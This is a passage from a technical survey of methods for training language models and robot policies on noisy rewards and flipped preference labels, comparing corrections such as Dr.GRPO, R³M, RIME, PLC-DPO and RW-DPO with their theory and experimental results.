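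### In Dr.GRPO, the correction is a change of scale

Dr.GRPO doesn't cancel the stretch. Subtracting the group mean still removes the shift by ρ+, which leaves only the division by J:

corrected advantage = uncorrected advantage / J.

The theory allows each prompt its own error rates. If prompts differ in J, dividing by J strengthens the updates on the prompts where the checker is least reliable and restores the clean balance between prompts. In their experiments, however, El Mansouri and colleagues estimate one pair of rates for the whole dataset. Every advantage is then multiplied by the same number, and the objective becomes

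(1/J) × [uncorrected reward term − Jβ × KL penalty].

This is ordinary Dr.GRPO with a KL weight of Jβ and a learning rate 1/J times as large. At J = 0.5, a developer could get the same result by halving β and doubling the learning rate, without correcting any rewards.

As predicted, a KL weight of Jβ restores the clean fixed point. But neither random errors nor the correction changes the direction of the reward gradient. Without a KL penalty, the correction only makes the steps larger and magnifies their random variation equally. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients, cancel most of that increase. With such an optimiser and a weak penalty, the theory therefore gives little reason to expect the accuracy gains of up to 6.7 points that the paper reports.

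### Estimating the error rates

To find ρ+ and ρ−, a developer needs responses whose correctness is already known. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the estimate of J is within a relative error δ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − η, if there are at least

2 log(4/η) / (δ²J²)

correct responses and as many incorrect ones. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, that is about 3,500 of each at J = 0.5, but about 88,000 of each at J = 0.1. The worst checkers need the most calibration data.

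In the mathematics experiments, the researchers set aside a fifth of the training set, which gave 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers. For the two reward models, with J = 0.46 and J = 0.59, the formula guarantees errors of at most 23.5% and 18.4%, respectively. These bounds are conservative, as the usual standard errors suggest about 10% and 6%. In Dr.GRPO such errors matter little because they only rescale the updates by the same percentage.

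A larger problem is that the calibration answers may not resemble those the checker will evaluate. The researchers made the incorrect ones by changing some numbers in correct answers. A reward model might detect such edits easily and still accept a language model's plausible mistakes, or the reverse. More calibration data of the same kind would not reveal this. The policy's mistakes also change during training, while the estimated rates stay fixed.

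Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, calibrate on realistic attempts instead. Their agents operate a computer by clicking and typing, and an image-reading model judges from the final screenshot whether the task is done. For each application, the researchers reserved 20 of 60 tasks, labelled the outcomes by hand and estimated separate error rates for macOS, Windows and Linux. They then trained the agents using PPO with the corrected reward. Success rates averaged 5.1 percentage points higher than with uncorrected rewards.

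Separate rates for each system could help a model trained on all three, because they restore the balance between systems. But the best results came from training a separate model for each system. Each run therefore had only one pair of rates, so the correction only shifted and stretched the reward, as in Dr.GRPO. The gain must have come from the change of scale, from how PPO responds to negative rewards, or from differences between runs.

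### Backward and forward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai et al., 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction is the corrected reward described above. Gupta and Joshi note in their survey that it requires both error rates and becomes noisy as J shrinks. With ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0.5, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4. They still average 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, but chance dominates each update.

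The forward correction avoids dividing by J and needs only the false negative rate, ρ−. It gives each accepted response a weight of ρ− and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − ρ−). The resulting update points in the right direction on average, though it may be too small. At ρ− = 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7, so correct responses average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. With ρ+ = 0.2, incorrect ones average 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5, which is −J. On average, training directly lowers the probability of incorrect responses only, which shifts probability to correct ones.

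These weights equal the recorded reward minus (1 − ρ−). Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average policy gradient, so the uncorrected rewards would give the same average direction. Under random errors, the forward correction can therefore reduce or increase the variation between updates, but there is no bias in direction for it to correct.

Gupta and Joshi report the forward correction's best result on errors that were not random. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without the correction. It estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the checker's rejections. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

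Both approaches fail when answer keys are wrong, because the error on a given prompt is the same every time. Suppose half of the keys are wrong and the developer estimates J = 0.5 for the whole dataset. Dividing by J doubles the push towards the key's answer on every prompt, whether or not that answer is right. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the forward correction performed about the same as plain GRPO when half of the keys were wrong.

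Correcting the reward with average error rates also makes exploitable weaknesses worse. In the earlier example of a checker that accepts 95% of answers containing a certain phrase, an answer with the phrase earns 0.25 more reward than a correct answer. The correction raises that advantage to 0.42.

### Treating false labels as outliers

All the corrections so far apply the same rule to every label. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead let a few labels be exceptions. Their method, R³M, gives each comparison i its own adjustment δ_i, so that the probability of the recorded choice is

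σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ_i).

A large δ_i explains a surprising label without changing the rewards. To stop the method from explaining every label this way, the loss adds a penalty λ|δ_i|. Training alternates between updating the reward model and setting each adjustment to its best value,

δ_i = max{log(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser)), 0}.

The same approach works for DPO, with the policy's implicit rewards in place of the reward model.

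This caps each label's influence. Ordinary training updates the rewards with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability that the rewards alone assign to the recorded choice. Whenever δ_i is positive, the adjusted probability is 1 − λ, so the strength is λ. R³M therefore updates with strength 1 − p or λ, whichever is smaller. With λ = 0.1, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 1 has strength 0.1 instead of 0.73. At the start of training, all gaps are about zero and p is about 0.5, so every label counts as an exception until the model has learned enough to distinguish exceptions from other labels.

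The method does not need a flip rate, and the theory allows the exceptions to follow any pattern. For a finite set of prompts and responses, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the fitted rewards is at most a constant times

(s + M)/n,

where s is the number of corrupted labels, M is the number of prompt–response combinations and n is the number of comparisons. The error goes to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. If a dataset grows from 10,000 to a million comparisons, the number of corrupted labels may grow from 100 to 1,000, for example. If 5% of labels are always false, s/n stays at 0.05 and the theorem no longer promises the true rewards, however much data there is. Random flips at a constant rate are of this kind.

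The theorem also does not show that R³M is better than ordinary training. It sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss where each label has a weight of 1/n. Increasing δ_i then always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the rest of the loss, so the best value of every δ_i is zero, and R³M becomes an ordinary reward model. The proof therefore shows that ordinary training also recovers the true rewards when corrupted labels become a vanishing share of the data. The evidence for R³M comes from experiments with smaller penalties, in which it usually beat ordinary training on simulated control tasks.

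### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses resist random flips at any rate below one half. Let z be the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the recorded winner and loser. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K. With a flip rate of ε, its average is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Flipped labels shrink a symmetric loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate ε. The simplest symmetric variant of DPO replaces −log p with 1 − p. However, the policy then learns only the order of two responses and not the size of the reward gap, which the KL-penalised objective needs. If "28" wins 73% of recorded comparisons, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit win rate is 100%, and the same is true if "28" wins only 51%.

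SLiC's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), is symmetric when z is between −1 and 1. In the film-review test by Chowdhury and colleagues, SLiC's final average reward was 0.90, slightly above DPO's 0.88 and well below robust DPO's 0.99.

Outlier-suppressing losses lie between the DPO loss and the symmetric loss. One example is (1 − p^a)/a, with a between 0 and 1, where p is the probability the policy assigns to the label. It approaches the DPO loss as a goes to 0 and equals the symmetric loss at a = 1. The strength of each update is p^a(1 − p), so a label with very low p has almost no effect.

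Distributionally robust variants of DPO can weight labels in nearly the same way as the outlier-suppressing loss. These variants reweight the training data within a limit. They usually use the worst-case weights, which emphasize labels with a high loss, including false ones. To resist flips, they have to use the most favourable weights instead. If the limit is a KL penalty of strength τ, each label's weight is then proportional to p^(1/τ). This matches the outlier-suppressing loss with a = 1/τ, apart from a factor that all labels in the batch share.

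The following table compares the strength of an update when the policy disagrees with the label (p = 0.05), is undecided (p = 0.5) or agrees (p = 0.95). It uses ε = 0.2, λ = 0.3 and a = 0.5:

| Loss | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| FA-DPO with a constant flip rate | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
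| R³M | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Outlier-suppressing | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Symmetric | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Robust DPO is the only one that reacts more strongly than DPO to a label that the policy finds improbable.

Corrections that don't need a known noise rate still have a setting to choose. The right value depends on how noisy the labels are, and developers usually have to find it by validation. With unlimited labels, the outlier-suppressing loss multiplies every inferred gap by 1/(1 − a), so a = 0.5 doubles it. At ε = 0.2, this turns an inferred gap of 0.99 into 1.97, close to the true gap of 2. But at the same ε, a true gap of 4 comes out as 2.64, and with clean labels, a true gap of 2 comes out as 4. R³M's penalty has a similar effect. For the pair with a true win rate of 0.88, λ = 0.3 gives 0.89 and λ = 0.1 gives 0.96.

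Losses that suppress improbable labels also depend on the policy being right about which labels are improbable. At the start of DPO, every label has p = 0.5, so the most common pattern dominates the early updates. On the trap questions, where 80% of labels are false, the policy learns the mistake first, and the loss then suppresses the 20% of labels that are correct.

### What each correction needs and covers

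The guarantees in this table hold only under the conditions given above, such as enough data and a suitable policy class. The table includes Trim-K, from the work on label-flip attacks, for comparison.

| Correction | What the developer must supply | Corruption it covers |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Amount of smoothing | None exactly; it limits memorisation of single labels but shrinks reward gaps |
| Robust DPO | Flip rate ε | Random flips at one rate below one half |
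| FA-DPO | Features that predict flips | Pair-dependent flips that those features describe |
| Dr.GRPO correction | J | Random reward errors; with one J for all prompts, it only changes the scale |
| GRPO correction with variance estimate | ρ+ and ρ− | Random reward errors, if groups are large enough |
| Backward correction | ρ+ and ρ− | Random reward errors, with large variation when J is small |
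| Forward correction | ρ− | Random reward errors |
| R³M | Penalty λ | Any pattern of corrupted labels, if their share of the data goes to zero |
| Symmetric loss | Nothing about the noise | Random flips at any rate below one half, but it recovers only the order of responses |
| Outlier-suppressing or distributionally robust loss | Strength of suppression | Labels that contradict a mostly correct policy |
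| Trim-K | Maximum number of flips K | Any K flips, with a bounded effect on the policy |

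## Experiments: simulated control tasks with flipped comparisons

In a simulated control task, a program computes the true reward at every step, for example from how fast a robot runs. Researchers can hide this reward from the learner, train a policy on comparisons alone, and then score the policy on the hidden reward. They measure the harm from corrupted comparisons by comparing this score with that of a policy trained on clean ones. Experiments with language models usually have to rely on another model's ratings of the responses instead of a true reward.

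The standard design comes from *B-Pref*, a benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021). A scripted teacher, a short program, adds up the true rewards in each of two trajectory segments and labels the one with the higher total as preferred. Some versions imitate human habits, such as skipping uninformative pairs or weighting the end of each segment most heavily. The "mistake" version reverses each label with probability ε. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mistake teacher was especially harmful and that flipping only 10% of the labels dramatically degraded performance.

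Cheng and colleagues measured how flipped labels affect PEBBLE, a common method that alternates between collecting labels, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model and improving the policy. On Walker, where a two-legged figure has to walk, PEBBLE's average return was 877 out of 1,000 with clean labels and 749 with 10% flipped. With 30% flipped it was 431, even though the learner received 1,000 labels instead of 500.

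Policies in these tasks maximise the learned reward without a KL penalty, so random flips at rate ε should only multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.3, 1,000 labels would be worth about 160 clean ones. The experiments agree, at least in direction. With 30% of labels flipped, doubling the total number of labels raised the return of RIME, the method Cheng and colleagues propose, from 493 to 741 on Walker.

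### Filtering out suspicious labels

RIME adds a filter and a warm start to PEBBLE. The filter uses each label's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model gives the recorded choice. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below a threshold and sets aside most of the others. If p is below 0.001, it reverses the label and trains on the reversed label.

The threshold relies on a gap between the losses of correct and false labels. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, every false one must have a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)). For ρ = 0.2, this minimum is 1.71, so any threshold between 0.2 and 1.71 would separate the two groups. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted in the previous update. It also adds a margin, which shrinks during training, to avoid rejecting correct labels just because the behaviour is unfamiliar.

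A filter of this kind needs a reward model that is already mostly right. Before collecting any labels, PEBBLE trains the policy to explore by rewarding it for reaching new states. RIME gives its reward model a warm start by training it to predict this exploration reward, so the model doesn't start from random values and the policy loses less of what it learned while exploring. On Walker with 30% of comparisons flipped, the filter alone raised the return from 431 to 457, the warm start alone raised it to 483, and the two together raised it to 741.

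Cheng and colleagues also added other corrections to PEBBLE. These are the results with 30% of labels flipped, including two tasks in which a robot arm presses a button or uses a hammer:

| Method | Walker, return | Quadruped, return | Button Press, success | Hammer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Symmetric loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
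| Dropping the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing had almost no effect, as one would expect from the theory of random flips. The symmetric loss helped a lot on two tasks but little on the others. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for RIME on Hammer.

### Errors on close pairs and on clear ones

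Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M, their method that treats a few labels as exceptions, with three scripted teachers that differ in which labels they get wrong. The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model with every reward gap divided by τ, so most of its errors fall on pairs with similar rewards. The myopic teacher gives earlier steps less weight, multiplying by γ for each step back from the end. The irrational teacher reverses the labels on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps.

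The table gives returns on HalfCheetah, a running robot, as a share of the return from training on the true reward:

| Teacher | Ordinary reward model | R³M |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, τ = 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Myopic, γ = 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Irrational, about 6% flipped | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Irrational, about 12% flipped | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Irrational, about 25% flipped | 0.09 | 0.21 |

R³M did better in every combination of robot, teacher and noise level except the one in the third row. But both methods did poorly when a quarter of the labels were wrong and all the errors were on the clearest pairs. On the other two robots, R³M reached only 0.26 and 0.16 under these conditions. The comparison may favour R³M slightly, because Bukharin and colleagues chose settings using the true return and R³M has one more setting to tune.

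### Learning from a fixed dataset

RIME and R³M collect new behaviour as they learn. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) instead studies offline learning from a fixed set of trajectories, with labels for only 100 to 500 pairs. Most of these labels come from people, so some may be wrong even before the researchers flip any.

The SARA method puts all the preferred trajectories in one set and all the others in a second set, instead of fitting a reward gap for each pair. It trains a neural network to summarise each set so that the two summaries differ as much as possible. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the summary of the preferred set. A few misplaced trajectories should have little effect on that summary.

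Across six tasks, SARA's score changed by no more than about 5 points between 0% and 20% flipped comparisons. Some competing methods were much less stable. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a method that learns a policy directly from comparisons scored 108 with no flips and 29 with 20% flipped. Its score rose to 55 at 40%, so chance probably explains part of the drop. At 40%, SARA's scores fell on several tasks, for example from 85 to 66 on another Hopper dataset.

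However, a stable score in offline learning is weak evidence of a good reward. On a dataset for a walking robot with 40% of comparisons flipped, the Preference Transformer, another method in the comparison, learned rewards that correlated at −0.14 with the true ones. Its policy still scored 94, compared with 108 for a policy trained on the true reward. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, and this dataset includes many expert trajectories, so the policy could walk well without a useful reward. The correlations are therefore better evidence for SARA than its scores. On the same dataset, SARA's rewards correlated at 0.84 with the true ones with no flips and at 0.51 with 40% flipped.

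### Steering a trained robot policy

A diffusion policy produces a robot's actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in many small steps. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) adapts DPO to such policies. It trains the policy to satisfy only a share 1 − γ of the labels, where γ is an upper estimate of the share that are false, whereas ordinary DPO trains it to satisfy all of them.

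The RoDiF experiments started from policies that could already perform a task in several ways and used comparisons to teach a preferred way, such as passing an obstacle on the left. In the obstacle task, the policy chose the left side 20% of the time before training. After training with RoDiF, it chose the left 88% of the time with clean labels and 84% with 30% of labels flipped. The best of three other methods reached 71% with 30% flipped. On a task of stacking blocks in a preferred order, RoDiF's rate fell from 52% with clean labels to 41% with 30% flipped, still above the 26% before training.

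Two design choices make the noise easier to handle. On the obstacle task, Vatsa and colleagues set γ according to the true flip rate, which a developer would not normally know. They also paired every preferred trajectory with every other one, so each trajectory appears in many pairs, and at a flip rate of 30% most of its labels are still correct.

### Flips that depend on the behaviour

Most of these experiments flip labels at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with eight patterns of non-random flips, at overall rates from 10% to 40%. The main patterns are:

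- **Distance:** flips are more likely when the two trajectories are similar. A variant measures similarity with a neural network.
- **Magnitude:** flips depend on how much the two trajectories differ in the force applied at the joints.
- **Margin:** the teacher reverses the labels on all the pairs that the current reward model considers closest.
- **Hybrid:** the choice of pairs combines the margin rule with distance or magnitude.

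They also built an adversarial pattern aimed at RIME's filter, which flips the labels whose false versions look most plausible to the reward model.

In 65 of 96 comparisons across three locomotion tasks, RIME had a lower return under these patterns than under random flips at the same rate. This happened in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah, another running robot, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker.

The more surprising result is that PEBBLE, which has no filter, sometimes did much better than RIME. These are the returns on Cheetah:

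| Flips | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | RIME | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Random | PEBBLE | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Margin | RIME | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Margin | PEBBLE | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |
| Distance and margin | RIME | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Distance and margin | PEBBLE | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

PEBBLE earned higher returns when labels were flipped by the combined distance and margin rule than when they were flipped at random. The rule flips labels on pairs of similar trajectories, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. Yet with 40% of labels flipped this way, the robot trained with RIME barely moved.

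The filter struggles to catch such flips because it relies on loss. If the reward model scores two trajectories equally, p is 0.5 whichever one is labelled as better, so correct and false labels both have a loss of 0.69 and no threshold can separate them. Random flips also affect pairs in which one trajectory scores clearly higher, where a false label has a much higher loss than a correct one.

Once false labels on close pairs pass the filter, the reward model trains on them. The filter may then misclassify correct labels on similar pairs as false, and discard or even reverse them. This would explain why RIME does worse than a method that uses every label, although returns alone cannot confirm it.

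The results for magnitude flips also support this explanation, because these flips follow a regular pattern that a filter can detect. On Walker at 30%, PEBBLE's return was lower with magnitude flips than with random ones (209 versus 535), while RIME's was higher (625 versus 363). Li and colleagues suggest that RIME learns to recognise labels on pairs with large forces as false.

Their tables of final returns support a narrower claim than their conclusion that methods without a filter outperform RIME in most settings. On the locomotion tasks, at least one of three unfiltered methods beat RIME in 51 of 96 settings, but taking the best of three gives those methods an advantage. Compared directly with PEBBLE, RIME won in 62 of those 96 settings and in 51 of 60 on three robot-arm tasks. Cheetah was the only task where PEBBLE won more often. Each return is an average of just five runs, often with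 a standard deviation above 100, so single comparisons are weak evidence.

A developer who knows what triggers the errors can do better than a general filter. For distance flips on Walker, Li and colleagues removed as many of the most similar pairs as there were flipped labels, which consistently beat RIME alone. Removing the more similar half of the pairs, which doesn't require knowing the flip rate, also helped at flip rates of 30% and 40%. Like the flip model in FA-DPO, this remedy depends on knowing which features predict the flips.

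### Scripted teachers and real judges

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to judge pairs. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, yet training on its labels gave a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, so its labels on clear pairs were still informative. With two larger models, however, the models' own errors did more harm than random flips at the same rate. Li and colleagues ran each of the larger models only once.

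Human judges also seem to struggle most with similar behaviour. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared an error-free scripted teacher with the majority vote of 50 people per pair. They trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run, using ten rounds of labels. The table gives average returns as a share of those from training on the true reward:

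| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of labels | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round of labels | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In a separate test after the first round, when behaviour was still mostly random, human labels gave better policies than scripted labels on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people guided the policy less well once its behaviour came close to the goal. Training only on pairs where the people largely agreed did not help much.

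The scripted teacher has an advantage in this comparison because it judges by the same reward that later scores the policy. People may have a different idea of the task. The policy that learned to "walk" from human labels ran, with both feet leaving the ground.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with five students without a robotics background. The students gave 100 labels to teach a Hopper to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert's reward function. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If those errors had been random, the 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four clean ones, based on the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)². Four comparisons are unlikely to teach a backflip, so the students' errors probably fell mostly on pairs where the choice mattered little.

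### Keeping the true reward in training

False labels do less lasting harm when they only guide exploration and the true reward still defines the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, study tasks with a true reward that is 1 when an object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. A robot may never reach the goal by chance, so they use comparisons of images to learn a potential Φ, an estimate of how promising each state is. The policy then trains on

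true reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole episode, the discounted sum of the added terms is −Φ(first state), as long as Φ is zero at the end. The robot's actions cannot change this sum. False labels can therefore send the robot the wrong way for a while, but they cannot change which policy is best.

To test this, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model that judged the images with a scripted teacher whose accuracy they controlled. They then trained a robot arm to open a door, repeating the training 20 times at each accuracy level. Labels that were at least 60% accurate sped up learning. Labels that were less than 50% accurate tended to slow it at first, because they taught the robot to avoid the goal. But even when every label was wrong, the policy learned the task and eventually did better than one trained on the true reward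 alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misguided exploration may be more efficient than none.

Adding a learned reward directly to the true reward does not give this protection. It interfered with learning a good policy on three of the five tasks used to compare the two approaches, including pressing a button and turning on a light. A potential keeps the best policy unchanged only because the true task reward remains in training, and developers often use preference labels because they have no such reward.

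## Experiments: language models trained on flipped comparisons

No program can compute how good a summary or a piece of advice is, so experiments with language models need a stand-in for the true reward. In most of these experiments, researchers take a public dataset of comparisons, swap the winner and loser in a chosen share of pairs, and train a policy with each method. A judge then compares each policy's responses to new prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, usually with ties counted as half.

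In this design, "clean" only means that the researchers added no flips. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared the labels on 8,000 unaltered pairs from the widely used UltraFeedback dataset with the scores of a separate reward model, and the two disagreed on 22.9% of pairs. The reward model may be wrong in some of these cases. But if a fifth of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would leave 38% wrong, and the signal factor would be 0.24 instead of 0.4. A developer who assumed a flip rate of 0.3 would then correct for only part of the noise.

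The judge is usually a model too, and the choice of judge affects the result. Cho and colleagues used the same reward model as their main judge. With that judge, a policy trained with their method won 77% of comparisons with DPO on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses, it won 61%.

### How fast win rates fall

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, avoided hidden label errors by treating a reward model's preferences as correct. They trained this 11-billion-parameter "gold" model on human comparisons. They then used it to label pairs of responses from a much smaller policy, and corrupted those labels before training the policy with DPO. They also used the gold model to compare the trained policy with the reference policy.

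When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the reference policy at 45%, but fell below it at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The 30-point drop applies only near 50%, although Xu and colleagues cite it as a general result. The curve resembles the one Im and Li derived for accuracy, which is nearly flat at first and then steep.

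Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect pairs of responses with similar rewards. In one, the labeller chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with every reward gap divided by a constant. In the other, the labeller's reward estimates contained random errors. All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same overall error rate.

Raising the KL weight β did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate further. This agrees with the theory, in which random flips already keep the trained policy too close to the reference policy. Discarding pairs with a small gap in gold reward helped against the two kinds of noise that affect close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The test overstates the benefit of filtering, though, because the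 filter used the same gold reward that defined the correct labels.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or uninformative

PLC-DPO, from August 2026, uses the policy itself to decide whether each label is clean, flipped or uninformative. It takes the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the recorded winner and loser, subtracts the running average of this gap, and divides by its running standard deviation. If z is the result, the three possibilities receive the scores

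clean: a + z/τ, flipped: b − z/τ, uninformative: c − |z|/τ′,

where a, b and c are fixed starting values and τ and τ′ set how strongly z counts. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that add up to one. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pushes the reward gap towards zero. Training starts as ordinary DPO and later applies the correction more strongly to pairs where one weight dominates.

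If the starting values are equal and a pair's gap is one standard deviation below the average, the settings from the main experiments (τ = 0.55 and τ′ = 1.15) give weights of 0.02 for clean, 0.91 for flipped and 0.06 for uninformative. At full strength, the reversed label then makes up about 70% of the pair's loss.

Because DPO training raises the average gap above zero, subtracting the average can make a pair count as probably flipped even when the policy agrees with its label, just less strongly than usual. This may be one reason the average weight for "flipped" was 0.27 in a run with only 5% of labels flipped, although errors already in the data could also contribute.

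How well the method detects flips depends on which pairs are flipped. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a flipped pair had a 73% chance of getting a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one (guessing would give 50%). When Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs instead, that chance was 29% with 5% of labels flipped, 49% with 20% and 59% with 30%. At 5%, the method treated the false labels as more reliable, giving them an average "flipped" weight of 0.07, compared with 0.28 for unflipped pairs.

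The table shows win rates by flip rate. The Vicuna columns use a 1.5-billion-parameter model and show win rates against DPO trained on clean labels. The columns for Nectar, another preference dataset, use a 7-billion-parameter model and show win rates against DPO trained on the same labels as the method being tested. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering, and Dr.DPO is a distributionally robust variant of DPO.

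| Method | Vicuna, 10% | Vicuna, 20% | Vicuna, 30% | Nectar, no flips | Nectar, 20% | Nectar, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| ROPO | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| "rDPO" | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 | 48.3 | 44.4 | 48.1 |

PLC-DPO did about as well as DPO on unaltered Nectar data and much better with 30% of labels flipped. ROPO was nearly as good as PLC-DPO with 20% or 30% flipped, but far worse than DPO when no flips were added. The "rDPO" row is poor evidence about Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO, because the paper cites a different method under that name, which penalises length.

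The Vicuna figures are also imprecise, since each of the 80 prompts is worth 1.25 points. When ordinary DPO was retrained on clean labels with three random seeds, it averaged only 41% against a fixed DPO run that should have performed equally well.

### RW-DPO: full trust unless the policy objects

RW-DPO, published by Luo and colleagues in October 2026, gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. It uses FA-DPO's loss with 1 − w as the flip probability, but estimates a separate weight for every pair, whereas FA-DPO predicts the flip probability from features. With separate weights, the method could treat any label that the model fits poorly as flipped, so it penalizes weights below 1. A weight of 0.5 removes a label's influence, and a lower one reverses it.

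The method also standardises the gaps, but without subtracting the average, so a label that the policy agrees with always keeps its full weight. In the main language-model runs, a label lost weight only if the policy contradicted it by more than 0.85 standard deviations. If the policy contradicts a label by one standard deviation, the weight settles near 0.90. With these settings the weight can't fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO ignored some labels almost completely but reversed none.

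Luo and colleagues show why it makes sense to be cautious when judging whether a label was flipped. Even a developer who knew a pair's true reward gap Δ would misjudge its one label at a rate of at least 1/(1 + e^|Δ|) if flipped and unflipped labels were equally likely beforehand. That is 12% for a gap of 2 and 27% for a gap of 1. In simulations where only clear pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO detected 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other labels. In the language model, it detected about 30% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the other labels.

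The language-model test used 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the same judge as PLC-DPO. Each score below is a win rate against DPO trained on clean labels, averaged over three runs of two epochs (passes through the data):

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
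| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO and cDPO both received the true rate of added flips. Robust DPO recovered part of the lost performance, while cDPO did worse than no correction, as the theory of random flips predicts. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO beat clean-label DPO at every flip rate, but the differences between them are too small to rank them.

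However, the two methods corrected different pairs. At 20% flips, 43% of RW-DPO's total correction went to false labels, compared with 20% of PLC-DPO's, which is no better than spreading the correction at random. This is hard to reconcile with the detection rate that Cho and colleagues report. One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, which had already trained on every label twice, while Cho and colleagues accumulated them during training.

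### Clean-label DPO as a yardstick

Most of the advantage of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO must come from something other than finding false labels. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO left about 70% of the false labels at full weight, yet its policy still beat DPO trained on clean labels. PLC-DPO also beat clean-label DPO, although its choice of labels to correct was no better than chance.

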